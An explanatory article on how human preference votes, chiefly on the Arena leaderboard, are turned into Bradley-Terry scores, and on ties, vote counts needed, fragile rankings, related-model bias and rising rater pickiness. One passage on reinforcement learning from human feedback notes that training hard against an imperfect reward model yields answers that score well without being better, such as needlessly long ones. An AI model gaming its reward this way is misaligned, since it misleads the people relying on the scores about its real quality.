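# Measuring AI progress with human preference and taste ratings

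## What counts as progress when people are the judges?

Human preference ratings are people's judgements of which AI output they like better, or of how good they find a single one. Developers and researchers rely on them for output that no program can mark, such as conversation, fiction, graphic design or research proposals. The people who give the ratings, called raters, may be volunteers, paid workers, experts or ordinary users of a product. Companies use the ratings to choose which version of a model to release and to train the next one, and public leaderboards use them to rank the models on the market.

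### Outputs without an answer key

A mathematics test comes with an answer key, so a person or program can grade it by counting the final answers that match. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when someone can check its result against a definitive truth in this way, and gives executable code as another example. Tasks that depend on aesthetics or creativity are non-verifiable because the criteria are subjective. A test with an answer key also has a maximum score. Once a system solves every problem, anyone who wants to measure further progress must write harder ones.

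Now suppose that two systems each write a poem about a winter morning. There is no answer key, so readers choose the poem they prefer. Even if a thousand readers all choose the same one, that shows only that it beat one rival, not that it deserves full marks. It may still be a weak poem, and a better one may appear next month. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on story generation, draws the same contrast between maths and programming, where a rule-based checker can return "correct" or "incorrect", and writing, which has no standard solution.

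Most requests to a chatbot fall somewhere between questions with a checkable answer and matters of taste. An answer about a medicine, for example, contains facts that a pharmacist could check, but also choices of tone, order and length that no answer key covers. In 2023, the research organisation LMSYS opened Arena (at first called Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explained that it relied on people because requests to assistants can be open-ended and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is "sometimes unattainable".

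### Two kinds of verdict, and their substitutes

A reader who picks one of two poems gives a relative verdict, also called a pairwise vote. Giving a single poem four stars out of five is an absolute verdict, because the reader judges it against their own standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) model that standard as a threshold in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. In their model, a voter shown two answers rejects both if neither reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one.

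A pairwise vote between two poems produces a winner whether both are dreadful or both are superb, so it cannot show whether either is good. Star ratings can, but only if different raters mean the same thing by four stars. Chiang and colleagues built Arena on comparisons because they thought it too difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading standard, and much easier to ask each person which answer was better.

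The simplest summary of pairwise votes is the win rate, the share of votes that one system wins against another. If voters choose system A over system B in 640 votes out of 1,000, A's win rate is 64 per cent. The win rate depends on the opponent, so A would win less often against a stronger system even if A's answers were the same.

Votes are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. They are slow to collect, so researchers often replace the voters with a second proxy, a large language model that evaluates the outputs (an LLM judge). Chiang and colleagues name two early tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to approximate human judgement. A single LLM judge is noisy and biased enough that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) spread hundreds of comparisons over several leading models. Averaging their verdicts reduces only the errors that the judges do not share.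 *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf LLM judges systematically underrated expert human writing compared with fluent prose from models.

Developers use preference votes to train models as well as to measure them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect votes on pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Many of today's assistants went through some version of this process, so the people who rate a finished model are often checking it against the same sort of judgement that shaped it. *Aligning Autoresearch* points out that the reward model can be no better than its raters. Training too hard against an imperfect reward model produces answers that score well without being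 better, and the standard example is answers that are needlessly long.

### One vote on Arena

Arena supplies much of the public evidence on human preferences about AI. LMSYS's December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update lists some prompts from visitors, including a request for five suggestions on writing software with fewer bugs and another for a short scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around a wisecracking adventurer.

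The visitor with the lamia types the request. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows the two scenes side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". If neither scene stands out, the visitor can write again, perhaps to ask for a different ending, and both models continue. The visitor then votes. In 2023 and 2024, the period that Chen and colleagues studied, the options were A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the scenes only after the vote. The November 2026 version of Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the same sequence of prompt, two anonymous answers, vote and reveal, after which the site draws new models for the next reply.

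The buttons record two kinds of verdict. "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" compare the two scenes with each other. "Both are bad" compares them with what the visitor hoped for, so it is the only absolute verdict of the four. Chiang and colleagues had offered it, along with "tie", for people who were unsure, while Chen and colleagues treat it as a rejection of both answers. The site does not ask for a reason, so either reading may fit a given click.

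Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing votes. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the official rankings. A model's answers sometimes reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image competed as "Nano Banana" in August 2025, according to Arena's news archive.

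Visitors write their own prompts, so they ask what they choose to ask, which is an advantage over a fixed exam. LMArena, as the site called itself in 2025, estimated that around 70 per cent of each month's prompts were new. As a result, though, normally only one person judges a given pair of answers. Nobody else votes on those two lamia scenes, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have agreed.

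### From student project to company

The site began as a project by students and researchers, many at the University of California, Berkeley. In its first week, at the end of April 2023, it collected about 4,700 votes on nine models. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had counted about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users in more than 100 languages, though 77 per cent of the conversations were in English. The total passed three million in April 2025.

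The team incorporated as a company that same month, and in September 2025 it began selling a service called AI Evaluations. Customers get an assessment of their models based on the reactions of Arena's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The site took its present name in January 2026. That June its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. He also reported annualised revenue of $100 million, a figure that projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. Customers pay by usage rather than by subscription, as The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) explained, so the rate could fall quickly. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena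 Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena's voters are unpaid. Its money comes from businesses that want to know what the voters like, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. The laboratories test variants on the site before release, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena positions when they launch a model. According to its *How It Works*, Arena also passes some of its users' feedback to developers to help them improve their models. A high rank is very valuable to a company, which gives it a reason to aim for the rank itself.

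### Whose preference?

A preference score can be designed to measure what a broad public prefers, what experts judge to be good, or what one person likes, so "people prefer it" can mean different things.

Arena aims to measure the preferences of the broad public. LMArena wrote that its leaderboard should show "which AI models people genuinely prefer". Its score is a population-level rating, which pools many raters' judgements into one number. The raters are people who chose to visit a website for comparing AI models. They are a large and varied group, but nobody selected them to represent humanity or the customers of any given business.

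Expert judgement matters most where non-experts cannot see differences in quality. A reader without training in statistics may prefer the better-written of two research plans without noticing that its experiment cannot answer the research question. *Aligning Autoresearch* states that the preferences of non-experts "cannot certify" expert quality. Some studies therefore use panels of specialists, although they cost more and provide fewer ratings.

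Someone who wants an assistant for her own letters has little use for the average preference of 10 million visitors if she dislikes what most visitors enjoy. The model at the top of the leaderboard is the best guess for a person whose taste is unknown, but she might rank it fifth.

The three can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Seventy per cent of visitors might choose the winter poem that rhymes, a jury of poets might choose the other, and the woman with the letters might find both sentimental. It is misleading to measure one of these things and report another, for instance by presenting a win among the general public as proof of expert-level writing.

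### Liking an output and its being good

Whoever the judges are, what they like may differ from what is good. A person can enjoy a thriller they think is badly written, or admire a novel they don't enjoy. The difference is clear for factual questions, where a wrong date makes an answer worse, however charming it is and however many people vote for it. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in January that Arena's votes measure whether people prefer an answer, not whether it is correct.

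In matters of taste, people disagree about whether a work's quality can differ from how much its audience likes it. Some hold that a good poem is simply one that readers like, or like after enough reading, so a large and fair enough vote settles the question of quality. Others hold that a poem has merits that an inattentive crowd can overlook and a practised reader can point out, so a vote is only evidence of quality, and may be poor evidence.

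Comparing people's choices with a written list of what makes a text good may not settle whether good means liked. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, 2026) reports that the criteria people can put into words miss part of what they prefer, based on 2.8 million texts with 317 million human preference judgements in seven creative domains. The gap was widest in peer review and creative writing. For texts by human writers, a fuller predictive model matched people's choices more closely than the stated criteria did, and often contradicted those criteria. This result is compatible with the view that good means liked, in which case the list of criteria was incomplete. It is also compatible with the view that good means something else. Some of what moves readers may then have nothing to do with merit, and the data on their choices cannot show how much.

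### Which is better, by how much, and is the field advancing?

People bring these three questions to a preference score, and each asks more of the votes than the one before.

If "better" means "better liked," showing many raters the outputs of two systems and counting their preferences is enough to tell which system is better. The result holds for those raters and prompts.

Measuring how much better one system is than another requires a scale. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score. The difference between two systems' scores determines how often one is expected to beat the other. A wide gap means that voters reliably choose one system, but not necessarily that its outputs are much better. For example, if two posters differ only in that one has a misspelt title, the other might win nearly every vote. A real improvement in an argument might win barely more than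 half the votes if few voters notice it.

It is harder still to tell whether the field is advancing, because that requires comparing systems from different dates. In LMSYS's first table, from May 2023, Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, led with a score of 1169. In the December 2023 table, a 33-billion-parameter version scored 1093. Only the differences within a table are meaningful, since adding the same number to every score leaves the expected win rates unchanged. The set of models had also changed, and by December it included GPT-4-Turbo, at 1217. Vicuna's lower score therefore did not reflect a decline. Measuring progress requires keeping older models in the contest long enough to compare newer ones with them, either directly or through shared opponents. Arena retires models that the public can no longer use, after which they collect no votes against their successors.

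## How do votes become a score, and when is a difference real?

We can compare two systems through a shared opponent by multiplying their odds of winning. Suppose that system A beats system B in 80 per cent of votes, and B beats system C in 80 per cent. A wins four votes for every one it loses to B, and B wins four for every one it loses to C. Multiplying these odds gives A sixteen wins for every loss to C, a win rate of about 94 per cent. Adding percentages doesn't work because each win rate is 30 percentage points above an even split, so adding both margins to 50 would have A beating C in 110 per cent of votes.

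This multiplication rule is called the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024).

### From votes to scores

Sums are easier to handle than products, so the model works with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. It gives each system a score, s, and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between two scores:

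log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

If there are no ties, the two probabilities add up to 1, and solving for the first gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores mean a win rate of 50 per cent. A lead of 1 means 73 per cent, a lead of 2 means 88 per cent and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent. Each further step adds less because a win rate cannot pass 100 per cent.

Log-odds add up along any chain of opponents, so A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, even if nobody has compared A with C. On a site with 129 models, 129 scores therefore fix the expected win rates of all 8,256 pairs. This additivity is convenient for a leaderboard, but it is an assumption about voters, and their votes may not fit it.

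The scores themselves come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Write W(A,B) for the number of votes that A won against B. The likelihood of the whole record is the product, over all pairs and both directions, of P(A beats B) raised to the power W(A,B). Its logarithm is a sum:

log L = Σ W(A,B) × log P(A beats B)

Zermelo showed that this expression has a single maximum and gave a simple procedure for finding it, according to *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026). The result holds only if no group of systems has won all its votes against the rest. If a system is undefeated, for example, raising its score always improves the fit, so there is no maximum. A small penalty on extreme scores prevents this. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people play two browser games built by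 AI coding agents and vote for the better one, uses such a penalty.

If there are only two systems and A won 640 of 1,000 votes, the best-fitting scores predict that A wins 64 per cent of the time. With many systems, no set of scores will match every pair's win rate exactly, so the best fit is a compromise in which each system's predicted number of wins, over all its votes, equals the number it actually won. A win that the scores already predicted with near certainty therefore hardly changes them, while an upset changes them more because it opens a gap of almost one full win between the predicted and actual totals.

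Arena also has to correct for showing some pairs of models more often than others. It steers votes towards pairs whose result is still uncertain, so Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would draw that pair. This keeps the frequently shown pairs from dominating the scores.

### A scale with no zero and no top

Arena reports the scores on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. If D is the difference between two systems in Arena points, then

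P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

One unit of s is about 174 points. A model with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 64 per cent of votes, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also notes. Since May 2025, Arena's default scores have adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, so the predicted win rate applies to answers of the same style, as *RSI Arena* (2026) explains for scores fitted in the same way.

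The formula uses only D, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and someone has to choose the level. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena fixed an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 and placed all the others relative to that. It could just as well have put Mixtral at zero. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and 1,500 is not "50 per cent better" than 1,000.

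The scale has no maximum either. The predicted win rate stays below 100 per cent however large the lead, so a new system can always score 100 points above the current leader. A reader therefore cannot tell from a score how far the best system is from the best possible answer.

*3D GameDev Arena* reports a score that is easier to read, a system's expected win rate against the average of its opponents, from 0 to 100. Its drawback is that adding ten weak systems raises the score of every system already on the list.

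### Ties

Voters can also choose "tie", which the formula does not account for. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose 1,000 votes between two systems split into 340 wins, 260 losses and 400 ties. Leaving out the ties gives a win rate of 56.7 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 47 points. Counting them as halves gives 54 per cent and a lead of 28 points. A gap in points therefore means little unless the reader knows how ties were counted.

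The treatment of ties also affects "both bad" votes, the only voting option that judges quality in absolute terms. *3D GameDev Arena* counts "both bad" as a tie, giving each side half a win, so a tie between two delightful games has the same effect on the scores as a "both bad" vote on two broken ones. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* drops "both bad" votes from its analysis of Arena data. Under either rule, the score does not reflect the voter's dissatisfaction.

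Some statistical models give ties their own probability. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a voter calls a tie when the difference between two answers falls below a threshold. Davidson's 1970 model instead adds a term for ties that is largest, relative to wins and losses, when two scores are equal. In both, ties become more common as the systems' scores get closer. Ameli and colleagues found that, with a single tie setting for all pairs, these models' estimates of ties on Arena were off by more than 10 per cent. Letting the tendency to tie vary between AI systems reduced the error about a hundredfold.

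### Why Arena gave up Elo updates

Arena began in 2023 with chess federations' rating method. It uses the same win-rate formula but computes the scores differently. After every game, each player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and the expected result. If K is 20, beating an equally rated player adds 10 points. The latest games count most, so a player who loses fifty games and then wins fifty ends up with a higher rating than one who wins fifty and then loses fifty.

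For chess players that makes sense, because people improve and decline. It also lets federations around the world update ratings without collecting every game in one place. In its December 2023 update, LMSYS pointed out that neither reason applied to its site, because it had the full history of votes and most models do not change after release. K was also hard to choose, since a large value made the ratings jump about and a small one kept new models from rising quickly. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) lists such settings among the reasons rankings can depend on a site's implementation.

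LMSYS first tried to remove the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes 1,000 times. The scores were stable, but the margins of error calculated from the same shuffles were too wide. LMSYS then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once, so their order no longer matters. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) state in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that if a system has a fixed true score, its fitted score approaches that value as votes accumulate, while its running Elo score never settles on it.

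The new method assumes that models stay the same, but a company can change a model without renaming it. LMSYS had been pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, so it split them into separate entries. To its surprise, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, which implies that the older version would beat the newer one about 57 per cent of the time. Many of the votes for the two versions came from different months and involved different opponents, so the gap might have come from differences in the voters or the opponents. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect new votes, and it was still doing well after 1,000 of them.

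### A gap of 24 points

The Chinese news site Phoenix reprinted Arena's overall ranking on 23 November 2026, in 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, give or take 10. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, new that week, had 1503, give or take 9. The difference is 24 points, so

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.871) = 0.534

Voters are expected to prefer Carbon's answer to Fable's in about 53.4 per cent of decisive votes (those that are not ties). Even the model in thirtieth place, with 1482 points, should win about 44 per cent of its votes against the leader. These small gaps may also reflect a ceiling effect, in which votes no longer distinguish well between strong models.

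How many votes would it take to confirm such a small difference? Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule from standard statistics. Let d be the win rate minus one half. Near an even split, the typical random error of a win rate from n votes is 1/(2√n). Under the usual 5 per cent standard, a test reports a difference when the observed margin exceeds 1.96 of these errors. To pass that bar in 90 per cent of attempts, the true margin has to be another 1.28 errors larger, or 3.24 in all. Setting d equal to 3.24/(2√n) and solving for n gives

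n ≈ 2.63 / d²

Here d is 0.0345, so the test needs about 2,200 decisive votes between the two models, and more votes in total because some are ties. Halving the margin quadruples the number of decisive votes needed, as these gaps in Arena points show.

| Gap in Arena points | Expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 130 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 520 |
| 24 | 53.4% | 2,200 |
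| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 25,900 |

The 7-point row is the distance between Carbon and the model in second place, Gemini 4 Argon.

Carbon had only 4,262 votes and Fable 5.2 had 5,216, both spread over many opponents. Yet their score ranges, 1517 to 1537 and 1494 to 1512, do not overlap. The leaderboard can separate the models because each has faced opponents whose scores rest on tens of thousands of votes. Indirect comparison takes more votes because each model's score has its own error. Each model needs roughly 4,400 votes, about what these two had, to match the precision of 2,200 direct votes between them. Replacing direct matches this way depends entirely on the assumption that log-odds add up along a chain of opponents.

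Since November 2025, LMArena has published two ranks for each model. The raw rank is the model's place in the list. LMArena defines the rank spread as the range from the best to the worst place the model could have, given every model's margin of error. Fable 5.2 was seventh by raw rank, but only two models had score ranges entirely above its own, so it could have ranked as high as third.

Even these spreads may be too narrow. A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, and some differences will look real by chance. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applied a stricter method, which limits the chance of even one such error in the whole table, to a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes. About half the models kept the same spread, and the rest got a wider one. Smaller arenas have much less data. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between eleven coding agents, no two neighbours in the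 ranking could be told apart with 95 per cent confidence, and the top agent's true rank might be anywhere from first to fifth.

### When a test finds nothing

Lee applied the rule to three collections of human votes. The first came from Arena. The second, Pick-a-Pic, contains choices between two images that different models made from the same prompt. The third, BigCodeArena, contains votes on computer programs that the voters could run before deciding. Lee called a comparison a near-tie if the win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%.

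| Votes on | Comparisons | Near-ties | Median margin d in near-ties | Votes needed for that median case, by Lee's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Arena) | 34 | 17.6% | 0.072 | 506 |
| Images (Pick-a-Pic) | 5,016 | 14.2% | 0.045 | about 1,600 |
| Code (BigCodeArena) | 66 | 41% | 0.049 | about 1,400 |

The last column is approximate. Putting the median margins for images and code into the rule gives about 1,300 and 1,100.

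These shares probably understate the problem. Each Arena pair had at least 200 decisive votes, but image and code comparisons were included with as few as ten. If two image models were equal, ten votes would split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time, and the comparison would count as a clear difference. The Arena pairs were also easy to tell apart, with a median margin of 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. The scores of the thirty leading models of November 2026 imply that every pair among them would be a near-tie.

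Most developers compare a new model with a slightly older one, so the margins are small, and they often have only a few hundred votes. Suppose the new version really wins 53.4 per cent of the time and the developer collects 500 decisive votes. The test will detect the improvement in only about a third of attempts. In the rest, the developer will see "no significant difference" and may well conclude that the change did nothing.

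That conclusion does not follow. If the 500 votes split 260 to 240, the new version's win rate is 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 47.6 to 56.4, so it might be anywhere from 17 Arena points worse than the old version to 45 points better. To show that two versions are equal for practical purposes, a developer has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough votes for the whole range to fall within that limit. Lee recommends reporting a comparison as underpowered when it has too few votes to detect the difference of interest.

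Lee also suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before paying for a full study. In Lee's example, 28 wins out of 50 give a margin of 0.06, so the study needs 731 votes. A pilot that small is a rough guide at best, because the random error of a win rate from 50 votes is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 6-point margin.

Shifting votes toward particular kinds of prompt will seldom help. Lee considered collecting more votes on the kinds where two models differ most, and proved that no such scheme does substantially better than proportional sampling when the difference is spread thinly over all kinds of prompt, as it appeared to be in Arena's votes. A more carefully chosen set of prompts can help. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, results for the same pair of models varied less from prompt to prompt than on Arena, by a factor of about 1.5, and the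 same number of votes separated models more clearly. However, the result then holds for those questions, and the margin may shrink when ordinary users bring their own.

The rule also assumes that votes are independent. Votes from a small panel, or on a handful of prompts, share the same quirks, so collecting more of them repeats the same error. A win rate of 55 per cent normally takes about 1,050 votes to detect, but Lee calculated that no number of votes would be enough if all the judgements had a correlation of 0.001 with one another. On Arena, nearly every vote for a given pair of models uses a different prompt, and Lee found no sign that votes on a shared prompt distorted the results.

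### Two votes out of 57,477

Margins of error describe what would happen if a site drew a fresh sample of votes from the same visitors. Huang and colleagues instead tested whether removing a few particular votes could change which model comes first. They could not try every combination, because there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes to drop from 57,000, according to MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). They therefore estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effect, and fitted all the scores again. The second fit is exact, so any change of order they report is certain, but the method can miss others.

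In an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to change which model ranked first. In both, one version of GPT-4 Turbo had lost to a far weaker model, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) or StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Without those two votes, it rose from second place to first, past another version of GPT-4 Turbo. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

A vote changes the scores most when the lower-rated model wins, so a careless vote can matter much more than a considered one. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT that many of the influential votes looked like mistakes. In some cases one answer seemed clearly better and the visitor had chosen the other, perhaps through a wrong click or lack of attention, though nobody can be sure.

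The researchers had to remove more votes on other leaderboards: 28 of 29,845 for a contest on images, 18 of 10,501 for one on web development, and 61 of 24,469 for one on search. MT-Bench, which used expert raters, was the most robust, and the researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes. Using LLM judges instead of people did not make rankings consistently more or less robust.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because someone has to pick the two votes deliberately. Deleting two at random would almost never matter. When the researchers ran the same check on NBA basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. First place is fragile when the two leaders are nearly level, and Huang and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores. Removing two votes can change which model ranks first, but it cannot overturn a lead of 100 points.

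A ranking that accounts for margins of error can still be fragile. In some of the contests Huang and colleagues examined, such a ranking put one model alone at the top, but removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead. A site could run this check before announcing a new leader, and anyone else can run it on the votes Arena publishes.

### A new version against the old one

So far we have assumed that one score per model is enough. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They looked at related models, such as two versions of one model, or a large and a small model of the same generation.

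In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu used an example about recorded music that gives a reason to expect trouble when comparing closely related options. Whether a listener prefers a symphony to a string quartet is a matter of taste, and the choice may go either way. Between two recordings of the same symphony, that taste no longer matters, and most listeners may pick the one with the better playing. The better recording then beats the other recording more reliably than it beats the quartet, even if it is only slightly better overall.

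The same thing can happen with chatbots. Suppose an answer's appeal to a voter is the model's score plus random variation that depends on the prompt and the voter's mood. Two related models write alike, so much of that variation affects both answers equally and cancels out when a voter compares them. With less noise, the same difference in scores produces a more one-sided vote. If the variation has a correlation of ρ between the related models and zero between unrelated ones, the vote is as one-sided as it would be between unrelated models with a score gap 1/√(1−ρ) times as large.

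Bakshi and colleagues estimated that factor, k, from the votes, leaving out ties. They multiplied the predicted log-odds by k, which equals 1 for unrelated models, and found the value that best fitted each kind of pair. It was 1.37 for two versions of one model (95 per cent range 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for two sizes in one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. It raises a predicted win rate of 55 per cent to 57 per cent, and one of 70 per cent to 76 per cent.

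Results against shared opponents implied that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 would beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 60.3 per cent of votes, a gap of about 73 rating points. In 7,797 decisive votes between the two, it won 64.7 per cent, a gap of about 105 points. With that many votes, chance is not a plausible explanation for the discrepancy.

The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Two versions of one model tied in 44 per cent of votes, against 35 per cent for unrelated models, so voters either could not separate them or separated them decisively. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, as on Arena, the factor for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the factor without ties was 1.24, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The three kinds of related models taken together still departed from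 the Bradley-Terry prediction in that set. The cause is also uncertain. Answers with similar wording produced more decisive votes, which fits the shared-variation explanation, but differences in what voters want could produce the same pattern.

This error has little effect on the leaderboard as a whole. About 89 per cent of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for the related ones moved the average model's score by 2.2 points and no model's by more than 8. The error is concentrated in comparisons between a new version and its predecessor, which matter most to a laboratory with a new version ready. If the laboratory predicts the result from the two models' scores, it will expect too small a difference.

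Direct votes between the two versions are a safer remedy than multiplying by 1.37, because the researchers could not establish that factors learned on old votes improved the predicted win rates for new models. In simulations based on their fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues gave a new version 300 votes against assorted other models, and the estimate of its win rate against the old version was typically off by 3.9 percentage points. With 300 direct votes, the error was 2.8 points. With 3,000 votes, the error fell to 0.9 points for direct votes but only to 2.7 for votes against other models, because extra votes against other models cannot remove a bias that comes from the formula.

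A direct win can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the gain. Suppose a new version beats the old one in 57 per cent of votes, which implies a gain of 49 points on the Arena scale. If the factor of 1.37 holds for this pair, the new version's score will be only about 36 points higher, because voters comparing it with other laboratories' models notice many other differences, so its small improvements affect their choices less. The laboratory can use the 57 per cent to decide whether to replace the old version, but it needs votes against rival models to know how much its standing among them has changed.

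## Do raters keep the same standard over time?

A model that stays the same can disappoint someone who has since used a better one. Users of ChatGPT and other assistants often complain that a model has become lazy or "got dumber". Sometimes the company has changed the model, but a complaint also depends on what the person expected. Arena's scores pool votes from different months, treating a vote in 2024 as equivalent to one in 2023.

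To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues needed votes on unchanged models from people who did not know which model they were judging. They found such votes in the public Arena records from 2023 and 2024.

### The same models, month after month

The researchers kept only votes between two frozen models. A frozen model is either a dated version that its maker offers as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or an open model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) were published in a single fixed release. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models at different times. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024.

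In their threshold model, a voter clicks "both are bad" when the perceived quality of both answers, q(A) and q(B), falls below the voter's threshold, r:

max( q(A), q(B) ) < r

With frozen models, that can happen more often for three reasons. Voters may raise r. They may read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q. Or the answers may really be worse, for instance because people ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in the first two cases.

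The arrival of better models would lower the overall share of "both are bad" votes and could hide a change in the voters. The researchers therefore estimated the trend within each pair:

P(both are bad) = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own constant, α, called a fixed effect, which accounts for everything about the two models that stays the same over time, including how good they are. The slope, β, then reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed.

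The regression estimated that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95 per cent range about 1.4 to 2.1), compared with an average share of 17.1 per cent. The rise also appears in a direct comparison of the fourteen model pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods (May to October 2023 and February to August 2024). The share rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent overall. One of those pairs was gpt-4-0613 against Claude 2.0, two of the strongest models of 2023.

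However, few pairs lasted the whole period. Most votes (92 per cent) were from 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs that had been on the site for about two months or less. The long trend therefore combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

Across all of Arena's battles, "both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. Yet models had improved so much that a typical one from the later month would be expected to score 78 per cent against a typical one from the earlier month. Over the same period, the share for a given pair of frozen models rose by 17.8 points. If the same rise applied to every battle, better models must have lowered the overall share by roughly 17 points, almost cancelling the rise.

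### More rejections, but the same winners

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 this share had no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. In 2023 the stronger model's share was less steady. It fell by up to 9 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and later partly recovered.

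Raters' absolute judgments therefore drifted, while their relative judgments held steady from late 2023. Psychologists would expect this, because raters don't need to remember a standard to choose the better of two answers on a screen. But the threshold model doesn't guarantee it. When raters raise their bar, fewer comparisons end in a decisive vote, and the stronger model's share of those votes stays level only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that remain.

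The drift can still affect a leaderboard that counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and 20 per cent of all votes are ties and 15 per cent are "both are bad". Counting ties and "both are bad" votes as half-wins gives the stronger model a lead of about 76 Arena points. If "both are bad" then doubles to 30 per cent, the lead shrinks to about 58 points, even though the stronger model still wins two-thirds of decisive votes.

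### Did the voters change, or something else?

Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in ways that should have removed the trend if something other than the voters had caused it.

| Other explanation | Comparison | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts became harder | Adjusting for language, code, maths and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| Prompts became harder | Only easy, single-question English prompts | 1.30 |
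| Companies ran the models differently | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Only changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Harsher voters replaced lenient ones | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Harsher voters replaced lenient ones | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The check on answer length matters because a company can give an unchanged model different hidden instructions or a lower length limit. Only 8 of the 40 models passed this check, but the trend held among them.

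Newcomers were harsher too. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Experience on Arena cannot explain a first vote, so these voters seem to have arrived with a higher standard. They may also have been different kinds of people from the early voters, which is why comparing each voter with themselves is important.

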